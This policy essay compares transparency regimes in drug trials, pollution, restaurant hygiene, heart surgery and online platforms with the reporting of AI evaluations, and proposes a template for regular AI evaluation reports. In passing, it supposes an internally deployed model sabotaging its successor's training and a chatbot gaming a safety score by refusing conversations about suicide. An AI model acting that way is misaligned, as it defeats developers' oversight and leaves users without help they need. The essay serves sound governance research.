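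A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The sponsor can't know the result by then. If no result ever appears, readers can see that one is missing, whereas they can't tell whether an AI developer ran a test it says nothing about.

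The sponsor must also name the primary outcome when it registers the trial. Otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and present whichever looked best as the main one. The sponsor can still write a misleading article, but anyone can compare the article with the register and see whether the primary outcome has changed. Someone has to make that comparison, though, and the 2022 follow-up notes that many journals still publish trials that sponsors registered late or not at all.

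The same law requires sponsors to post results on the register within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome, whether or not a journal has published anything. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, the posted tables must cover the participants, the primary and secondary outcomes, and adverse events. A company therefore can't comply by reporting only its best result.

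Sponsors can get extra time to report results for products the FDA has not yet approved, and the law exempts the earliest trials in people (phase 1) and feasibility studies of devices. The government took almost a decade to write regulations that settled which other trials the law covered. The first results under those regulations were due in January 2018.

### Full study reports in Europe

Since October 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the whole EU, has gone beyond summary results tables and published much of the evidence behind companies' applications. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency releases the company's overview and summary, its reports on individual trials, the trial protocols, and the statistical methods. The policy applies whatever the outcome, including when the company withdraws its application.

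EMA's rules on redaction are much stricter than those in any AI developer's policy. EMA generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential, so a company must justify each commercial redaction, and EMA reviews the proposals before publication. Labels in the published report show whether the redacted text was personal or commercial. By comparison, Anthropic decided for itself what to remove from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

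Publishing on this scale takes a lot of staff time. EMA stopped publishing for most drugs at the end of 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and the pandemic extended the pause until 2023. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that it published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures that year. An AI regulator that promised to check every redaction would need a similar budget, or its publications could also stop for years.

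### Rules without fines

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) assessed how well sponsors met the American reporting deadline once the regulations were clear. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of them, including 40.9% on time, and 1,523 trials had no posted results. The share posted on time had not risen since July 2018.

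Companies hiding bad results can't explain all the missing results. DeVito and colleagues found that companwere more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, and that the US government did worst, reporting only 31.4% of its trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that inexperience was part of the problem. Lawyers interviewed for *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said that sponsors often don't know about the requirement or forget the deadline. But once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to ever post the results, so they may well have withheld some of them deliberately.

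The newest American count is only a little better. The FDA announced in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, while DeVito and colleagues' figures imply 36.2% in 2019. According to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results*, the FDA did not disclose what period it examined, so the two counts may not be comparable.

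Sponsors risked little by missing the deadline. The law allows fines of about $10,000 a day, so a year's delay could cost a sponsor more than $3.6 million. But McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the FDA has never imposed such a fine, and that since 2013 it has sent 232 preliminary warnings and followed up eight with a formal notice. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when campaigners petitioned the FDA to do more, it agreed to make its preliminary warnings public but refused to start imposing fines.

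The FDA has recently become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, and in October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Formal notices may be effective even without a fine, since the FDA's public list of enforcement actions, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows a response letter for six of the eight notices.

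Europe has had a similar experience. EU rules that took effect in 2022 require sponsors to post results on a new register within a year. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner reports on the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors posted results on time for 116 and late for 20, and posted no substantive results for the other 98. Some had uploaded nearly empty documents. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Anyone who only counted uploaded files would have recorded these as compliant.

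National regulators in the EU can impose fines, but Bruckner was still asking when one would first do so. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026) lists reminders, better guidance and closer monitoring. EMA also plans to publish quarterly figures on the number of trials with results, starting by the end of 2026.

DeVito and colleagues think the lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance, but they can't prove it because they had no comparison group of sponsors who faced real fines. The antidepressant study supports their explanation somewhat, because the same companies gave the FDA a full account of trials that never appeared in journals. They needed the FDA's approval to sell the drug but faced no penalty if a trial went unpublished.

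### Periodic reports on marketed drugs

Even a large trial can miss a side effect that harms one patient in 20,000, so manufacturers must send regulators periodic benefit-risk evaluation reports after a drug goes on sale. The standard format comes from E2C(R2), a 2012 guideline that regulators and the drug industry wrote together. EU law uses an older name, the periodic safety update report.

Each report has a cut-off date, known as the data lock point. The company analyses what it knew by that date. In the EU, it has 70 days from then to submit the report, or 90 days if the report covers more than a year. Important information that arrives while staff are writing the report goes into a separate section. Without a cut-off date, the evidence would keep changing during the analysis, and regulators couldn't tell what one report covered or what the next should add.

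The report presents new evidence from the period alongside all the evidence gathered since the drug's development began. Suppose three patients have liver failure in each of six reporting periods. Three cases might look like chance each time, but 18 in total could justify a warning. The company also estimates how many people have taken the drug, so that regulators can work out a rate. California's new report on chatbots and suicide, by contrast, will give the number of referrals but not the number of users.

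Other sections cover changes since the last report, such as new warnings on the label or restrictions in another country. The company also lists safety signals (signs of a possible new risk that needs investigation) and marks each as new, ongoing or closed. It has to explain why it closes any signal. The company therefore can't leave a worrying finding out of the next report without explanation, the way an AI developer can leave a test out of its next system card. At the end, the company weighs the drug's risks against its benefits in light of the new evidence.

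The reports become less frequent as experience with the drug grows. The standard EU schedule is every six months until the drug has been on sale for two years, then once a year for two years, and then every three years. Regulators can set a different interval for a substance, for instance if a new risk appears. They also set common reporting dates for different companies' versions of the same substance so they can assess the evidence together.

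The public sees much less than the regulators do. EMA publishes the outcome of its assessments, including its scientific reasons for changing a drug's official information, but it does not routinely publish the companies' periodic reports. People can request them under the EU's access-to-documents law, although EMA may redact what it releases. In 2025 it received 732 requests for documents of all kinds, mostly from the drug industry. The periodic reports are therefore a good model for what AI developers should include in a regular report, but developers should make more of theirs public.

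### What would work for AI?

AI evaluations are harder to regulate than drug trials. Companies and regulators broadly agree on how to measure depression, but evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. A developer can also retrain a model or change its filters a week after testing it, whereas the pills on sale are chemically the same as those in the trial. Depression scales last for decades, but AI tests soon become too easy for new models. None of the three US state laws on frontier AI requires an official to approve a model before release, so developers have less reason than drug companies to hand over bad results.

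Much AI testing is also exploratory. Researchers try things during training to see what a model does, often without knowing what they are looking for. If they had to register every attempt, the register would be unreadable and they might try fewer things. The American trial law deals with a similar problem by exempting phase 1 trials from the duty to post results.

AI developers could limit registration to the evaluations they intend to use in deciding whether to release a model. They would register each one before the final round of testing. The entry would state the main measure, how the developer plans to elicit the model's capabilities, how it will choose the version to test, and what result would call for stronger safeguards. For a test concerning weapons, the developer could publish a hash of the entry and show the full text to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

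Exempting exploratory tests from disclosure would create a loophole if developers could call a test exploratory after seeing a bad result. They should therefore have to disclose any alarming result that bears on the release decision, whether or not they registered the test. A reassuring result from an unregistered test would be weak evidence, because readers couldn't know how many other tests the developer had tried.

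Naming the main measure in advance would have helped with Anthropic's February staff survey. If Anthropic had registered the first answers of all 16 respondents as its main measure, it could still have contacted the five who gave a more worrying answer, but it would have had to report the original answers first and explain the follow-up as a departure from the plan.

The hardest part for AI developers to copy is proof that a test was registered before it was run. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so a company would struggle to run one in secret and register it afterwards. An AI developer can run an evaluation on its own computers in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the test. To detect this, someone outside the company would need to compare the register with the company's computing logs. The independent auditors that Illinois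 will require from 2028 could do this if they had access to those logs.

When a model or test changes, the developer should add a dated amendment to the test's registry entry. If it retrains the model after registering a test, it can add the new version to the entry and either repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies. If a test becomes too easy, the developer can run the old and new tests once on the same model before dropping the old one. Readers could then tell whether a change in results came from a safer model or a harder test, much as regulators can compare new evidence with cumulative evidence in a drug report.

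A 12-month deadline is too long for AI results. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and had already reached GPT-5.6 by August, so results published a year after release would often describe a model that few people still used. Developers should publish the results that inform a release on the release date, except for details they have a good reason to delay. For a model used only internally, the deadline could run from the date the developer decides to start using it.

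AI developers could easily adopt the cut-off date, and Anthropic already uses one in its risk reports. Intervals that lengthen with experience are less suitable. Regulators can wait three years for a report on an old drug because the drug stays the same and millions of people may have taken it. Years of experience with one AI model are much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, so the schedule should start again with each major increase in ability or change in use.

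No US agency can refuse to approve an AI model the way the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but the journal editors' success in 2004 suggests that private organizations could supply some of the pressure. Large business customers could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had registered its release evaluations, and outside testers could make registration a condition of working with a developer. They would have to act together, as the editors did, because developers could otherwise go to the customers and testers who asked for least.

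Even a poorly enforced register makes unreported trials visible. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results, and rank sponsors by them, because each entry names the sponsor and the date the trial finished. Nobody can do the same for AI developers, because there is no public record of which tests they ran.

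## When has public reporting changed what companies do?

A public report changes what a company does only if someone reads it and reacts in a way the company cares about. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe a chain of events in which a rule makes a company publish information, readers such as customers, investors or officials use it in their decisions, and the company notices the changed decisions and responds. Even when all of these steps happen, the rule can fail to achieve its purpose. The US Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers used them to lose weight, and some bought low-fat foods that were high in calories.

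Public reporting often fails to change what companies do because people rarely go looking for information. They are more likely to use it if they value it, understand it and have it in front of them when they make a decision. Fung and colleagues judged three of eight American disclosure rules highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a later book covering 18 policies, warns that such rules are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

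### Toxic releases

In 1986, after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers must publish how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory releases into the air, water or ground every year. Manufacturers' reported releases fell by 34% between 1987 and 1992, according to Tiefenbacher and Solecki in *Pollution Prevention*.

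Companies responded mainly to legislators and regulators, who had wanted stricter rules for years and now had figures to support them. Neighbours and customers had little influence. Fung and colleagues found no apparent effect on house prices, and most advocacy groups did not build campaigns around the data. Share prices of heavy polluters fell after the first reports, but the effect was short-lived. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first figures came out, so they were acting on the reaction they expected.

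Critics doubt that all the reductions were real. Factories mostly estimate their own releases, and a factory can lower its total by changing its estimation method or its definition of a release. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) describes how researchers telephoned factories to check how much of their reductions came from changes in operations and production. Fung and colleagues report that some decreases existed only on paper. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution* reports that the estimates sometimes dramatically understate pollution.

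Real reductions in pounds released can also be misleading. If a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of one solvent with 100 pounds of another that is 20 times as toxic per pound, its reported releases fall by 90%, but their total toxicity doubles. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which encouraged managers to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the toxicity.

Even if every reduction were real, it would be hard to show that the reports caused it, because other pollution laws were changing factories at the same time. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior*, a study of oil refineries, points out that excluding the chemicals those laws regulate doesn't solve this problem, because the laws also change a plant's ingredients and processes, which affects its releases of other chemicals.

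Long-run trends are also hard to interpret. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) roughly doubled the list of chemicals in 1995, so a fair comparison includes only the original ones. Using those, the Mackinac Center, a think tank, calculated that releases fell 42% from 1988. EPA's *Trends in Releases* reports a 21% fall from 2013 to 2022, but the largest contributor was a drop in the waste that metal mines disposed of on land. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant can learn almost nothing about it from that national figure.

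### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant a card after its hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80–89 and a C for 70–79. Cities within the county could require restaurants to display the card in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result as they walked in.

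In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie tested whether displaying hygiene grade cards affected restaurants' revenue and hygiene. They matched inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on 13,544 restaurants' sales. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Compulsory cards also raised inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points.

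That rise might have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. A change to the scoring rules in July 1997, before the cards existed, had already raised scores by about 8 points, presumably with no improvement in hygiene. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at an outcome that inspectors didn't control, and found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California and to other digestive illnesses. This finding made the Los Angeles cards the standard example of successful disclosure, and Fung and colleagues relied on it when they rated the cards highly effective.

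The finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reported cases of illness. The paper found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, including Los Angeles, just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Admissions in Los Angeles were therefore already falling from an unusual peak, while the north, which the outbreak had not reached, had no such peak.

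The choice of comparison makes all the difference. Economists estimate the effect of a rule like this one with a "difference in differences":

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Neighbouring Orange County had the outbreak but introduced no grades. Between 1997 and 1999, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 11.0 in Orange County:

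(11.8 − 20.0) − (11.0 − 20.3) = +1.1

On this simple comparison, Los Angeles did slightly worse than a county without grades. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found much the same "effect".

Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that such an effect would have had to reach ten counties at full strength within three months, before inspectors could have visited every restaurant in Los Angeles. The outbreak is a much better explanation.

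Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores, so there is still good evidence that customers used the grades and that restaurants' grades improved. But without the hospital data, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, notes some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time.

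The evidence from New York City, which introduced letter grades in 2010, is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study by Firestone and Hedberg, who found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in 2011–2015, compared with the five years before. The study again compares one city with its surroundings, so a local outbreak or a change in the food supply could have distorted the result.

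### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states also published individual surgeons' rates. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked the worst.

Early studies of New York found that fewer bypass patients died after publication began. But a surgeon can lower their death rate by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon refuses ten of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2.9%. But if those ten have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.6. The states' risk adjustment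 could correct for this only to the extent that their data recorded each patient's condition, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows more about that condition than is in the data.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) avoided the problem by following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because a report card can affect whom surgeons choose to operate on but not who has a heart attack. The study compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It measured illness by what hospitals had spent on each patient in the year before the heart attack.

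Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but stayed level in other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by about the same amount everywhere. Surgeons in the two states had therefore shifted towards healthier patients. The number of operations rose, but the extra ones went only to healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit.

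Sicker patients did worse. Their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, as the earlier studies had, they also found that deaths had fallen, so the published measure improved even though care for the sickest patients got worse.

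The best objection to the study is that it covers at most the first four years of the report cards. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might have stopped operating and others might have improved. Even early on, the report cards led more of the sickest patients to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues don't conclude that report cards are always harmful. They suggest reporting on everyone with an illness rather than everyone who has an operation, so that doctors gain less by refusing difficult cases.

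Few patients seem to have used the report cards. Fung and colleagues cite surveys in which most patients didn't know about them or chose a hospital on the advice of friends, family and doctors. As with toxic releases, those being measured reacted more strongly than the public did.

### Reports from online platforms

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish figures on complaints every six months. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 complaints, YouTube about 215,000 and Facebook about 1,700.

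Facebook reported fewer NetzDG complaints than Twitter and YouTube because it put the NetzDG option on a separate form that was harder to find, and counted only complaints made through that form. Twitter and YouTube had added the option to their ordinary menus for reporting a post. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. Facebook said that it had followed the law and that the law was unclear.

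Nobody can say how much these reports changed the way platforms treated illegal posts, because the same law allowed fines of up to €50 million for failures such as poor complaint handling. The law also covered every large network at once, leaving no similar company for comparison. Readers could not use the reports to tell which platform was better run either, because a low number of complaints could mean few illegal posts or a complaint form that was hard to find.

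The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG. The largest platforms must report twice a year, and the first reports again came in different formats. Platforms also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million of these records from eight large social networks with the companies' reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter.

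The European Commission adopted common templates in November 2024, and platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025. The templates should make companies' figures easier to compare, although companies may still differ on which posts count as hate speech. The act also requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, the kind of figure OpenAI left out of its estimates of users in distress. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

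### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

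For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the notices that applicants are supposed to receive from 13 (3%).

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so these figures do not show that 95% of employers broke it. The compliance rate would be 5% if all 391 employers used a covered tool, but 36% if only 50 did. An employer with no audit on its website might use no software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might be hiding a bad result. The same ambiguity protects an AI developer that says nothing about a test.

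An employer that finds bias also has a reason not to publish its audit. Publishing could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, while fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Applicants have little power to respond, since few can turn down a job over an impact ratio. Fung and colleagues saw the same weakness in rules that make employers disclose hazardous chemicals, because workers had few other jobs available.

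### Which conditions do AI reports meet?

Five conditions recur in these cases: common definitions, a reader who is able to act, independent checks, a penalty for leaving things out, and measures that are hard to improve without improving the thing they measure. The cases differ in too many ways to prove that any one condition is essential, but each of them failed somewhere in a way that the missing condition helps explain. AI evaluation reports meet few of them:

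| Condition | System cards | Anthropic's risk reports | Confidential reports under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | No, developers choose their own tests and settings | No, Anthropic sets and revises its own thresholds | Partly, the contents are standard but the tests are not |
| Reader able to act | Partly, customers can choose another model | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, officials can demand information or recall a model |
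| Independent checks | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually, with exceptions |
| Penalty for omission | Weak | Mostly damage to reputation | Yes on paper, from August 2026 |
| Measures hard to game | Rarely | Partly | Partly, thanks to random samples of transcripts |

AI developers are furthest from having common definitions. Two developers that both report a "jailbreak success rate" may have used different attacks on different questions, much as Facebook and YouTube counted different kinds of complaint. Definitions also have to stay the same over time. If OpenAI adjusted its detector so that it flagged half as many users with suicidal plans, the reported share could fall from 0.15% to 0.075% without anyone being safer. The Toxics Release Inventory had similar reductions on paper.

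Public reporting can change what companies do even if few ordinary people read it. US banks must publish data on whom they lend to, by race, sex and income. Few borrowers study the figures, but campaigners use them to press banks to lend more fairly, and regulators consider them before approving a merger. Fung and colleagues rate this rule highly effective, and cite research showing that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied to merge. The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent to these regulators for AI. In the United States, large business customers have more leverage over AI developers than most readers do, but they need to be able to compare different models' results before they buy.

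Outside reviewers have corrected or challenged claims in Anthropic's risk reports, so independent checks can work. These checks remain voluntary for most developers, at least until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Penalties are even weaker, since a developer could probably leave an awkward result out of its California summary without breaking the law, much as a New York employer can decide that the law there doesn't cover its software.

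Finding measures that resist gaming may be the hardest condition to meet. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) quotes Leslie's warning that health insurers graded on a report card might change their behaviour "to get the best grade", even if the criteria were poor. A chatbot could improve its score for conversations about suicide by refusing to have them, just as surgeons improved their death rates by refusing sick patients. The remedy Dranove and colleagues propose for surgery would help here too. A developer could report what happened to everyone who raised the subject, including people the chatbot turned away.

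Some AI risks may not suit public reporting yet. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to consider other tools, such as fixed standards or bans, when experts don't agree on how to measure a risk or when no agency can supervise the reports. Loss of human control is one such risk, and a published score for it could give readers false confidence. But evaluators know how to count wrong answers, successful attacks and false alarms, and developers could report those now, using common definitions.

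## How could a regular public report on AI evaluations be structured?

Anyone designing a regular report has to decide when it is due and what it must include. If developers make these choices themselves, they can delay a report until their results are good or drop a measure once its results get worse.

### When should a report be due?

A report could be due when a developer releases a model, on a fixed calendar date, or when a model's abilities or its use inside the company change a lot.

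Developers usually report evaluation results when they release a model, because they already write a system card then. Staff are often rushing to finish the card before launch, and a manager won't want to delay a product over a missing confidence interval. If the card had to meet more requirements, the extra work would probably be done late and badly, by safety researchers who could have spent the time testing the model.

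A report due at release also comes too late for some risks, and some models are never released. While a model is still in internal use, it can sabotage the training of its successor, and an employee can misuse it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. It then gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic published a system card anyway, but a duty tied to general release would not have required one.

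Buyers and users need information when a model is released. A hospital deciding in April whether to adopt a new model can't wait for a report in July. A transparency proposal from Anthropic would require a system card whenever a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an old one. The need for information at release is a good reason to keep system cards, but it doesn't mean everything belongs in them.

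A calendar date is the easiest trigger to enforce because anyone can see that a report is late, but it delays disclosure. If reports cover calendar quarters and come out 30 days after each quarter ends, a change made at a random point in the quarter will be reported about 75 days later on average. A change made on the first day of a quarter will be reported four months later, and a developer could time a change to get that longer delay.

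If a developer reports soon after a large change, the public learns of it earlier than if the developer waits for the next fixed reporting date. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the growing automation of AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". A lot can change between fixed reporting dates. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

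The difficulty is deciding which changes are large. Delaney and colleagues break the decision into three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released to the public? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes its behaviour harder to check.
2. If so, does it undermine the developer's last safety case, meaning its structured argument that the risk is acceptable? If it does, an update is due within 14 days.
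3. If the safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If they have, a quarterly report is due.

The quarterly report covers small changes that don't trigger a report individually but can add up to a big one. If a developer ignored any improvement of less than 5 points over the previous version, four improvements of 4 points each would raise a score by 16 points without triggering a report. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last published result.

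Reporting after significant changes also depends on the developer noticing a change and admitting that it matters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that frequent triggers could strain staff and tempt companies to rush their reports or prepare them improperly. It recommends a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

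A combined design would use all three triggers but ask for different things at each:

| Trigger | What the developer publishes | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | System card with results for the released version | Release day | Buyers and users need results before they rely on the model |
| Calendar date | Full report on all models in use, public or internal | 30 days after each quarter | Models and safeguards change between releases |
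| Large change | Short notice of what changed, with details for officials | 14 days | Some changes can't wait for the end of the quarter |

Most of the analysis would go into the quarterly report, which can be written without the pressure of a launch. The system card could refer to that report for safeguards that haven't changed, and the next quarterly report could reuse the card's results. Companies on US stock markets already combine regular reports with short filings about major events. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both kinds to AI, with a permanent section in the annual report and a separate filing for AI incidents.

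Under this design, a developer can still start using a dangerous model before reporting on it. Requiring a report first would bring back the rush, and would be impractical because internal versions change so often. Readers would therefore have to use results from last quarter's models as evidence about this quarter's. That is reasonable only if the developer's safeguards would also work for somewhat stronger models and reports become more frequent when progress speeds up.

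### What have others proposed?

In an early proposal, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues modeled reports for AI developers on those that social media companies publish regularly. They wanted developers to start reporting while the industry was young. They based the reports' contents on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and compared those indicators with six government policies, hoping that overlapping requirements would make reporting cheaper. Evaluation results were only one of many topics covered. Several later proposals concentrate on models that developers use themselves.

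Charnock and colleagues list questions about internal models under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** how the models differ from public ones, and how they score on tests of research and software skills
- **Usage:** what the models do, and whether they work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitoring
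- **Governance:** which uses the company bans, who has access, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour

They would prioritise four questions: what behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the last has a numerical answer that readers could easily follow from one quarter to the next.

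The IAPS guide calls for evidence on whether a model, or a rogue employee, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues want all three covered because they expect the argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm will weaken as models improve. They also ask developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. The full reports would go to regulators, and the public would get redacted summaries. Details of staff vetting and access controls would go in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit them.

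The two proposals differ on which models to cover. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work, such as generating training data, even if the model is public. The guide focuses on systems that are riskier than the developer's public ones. A company that used its public model to write most of its training code would have to report under the first approach, but might not under the second. The first is better for tracking human oversight, because unsupervised work matters even when the model doing it is public.

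The guide requires a developer to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI, whereas Charnock and colleagues worry that companies will excuse weak practices by pointing to competitors with weaker ones. If public models became more dangerous every year, a developer could pass the guide's test each quarter while the total risk kept rising. A public report should therefore state the total risk as well as the risk added by internal use.

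Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has drafted recommendations for investors and other readers of company reports. The recommendations cover companies in any industry and are meant to fit into existing financial and public reports, according to its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies Are Using AI*. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the thinking behind them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They argue that benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. A company could therefore follow the recommendations well and still publish few evaluation results.

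Under their standards for good reporting, companies should use the same topics, formats and methods each time and publish on predictable dates. This would work for evaluations too. Their principle of materiality is riskier. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions, but the company makes that judgement first and might decide that an embarrassing result is immaterial. A fixed list of contents gives the company less room to leave such results out.

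Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint for federal law, focuses on how far AI is automating AI research. Developers would file a quarterly report, and another within four business days of a material change. The filings would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. The government would keep most of this confidential, but developers would have to publish summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. They would also have to publish regular risk reports, and evaluation results when they release a model. In October, DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported on a framework from the same group that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

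| Proposal | Main subject | When due | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | How companies build and distribute models | Regularly | The public |
| Charnock and colleagues | Models that do sensitive internal work | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | The public for summaries, regulators and evaluators for details |
| Delaney and colleagues | The riskiest internal models | Quarterly, and within 14 days if the safety case fails | Regulators |
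| Partnership on AI | Any company's risks and opportunities from AI | With existing company reports | Investors and other readers of company reports |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August blueprint | Automation of AI research | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | The US government |

### A template

A public report on evaluations could borrow from all of these proposals. It would have ten parts:

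| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Scope and cut-off date | Every model in use during the quarter, public or internal, and the last day the report covers |
| Evaluation inventory | One line for each evaluation, with its date, the model version and the reason for withholding any result |
| Fixed measures | About five measures, with definitions that stay the same |
| Results | Score, margin of error, sample size, settings and baseline for each measure |
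| Changes since last time | New or dropped tests, new thresholds, changed safeguards and corrections |
| Incidents | Number, short descriptions, and how much the models were in use |
| Decisions | What the developer did because of the results, and which results would have changed its mind |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, on what ground, and when it will appear |
| Outside review | Who checked the report, what they saw and where they disagreed |
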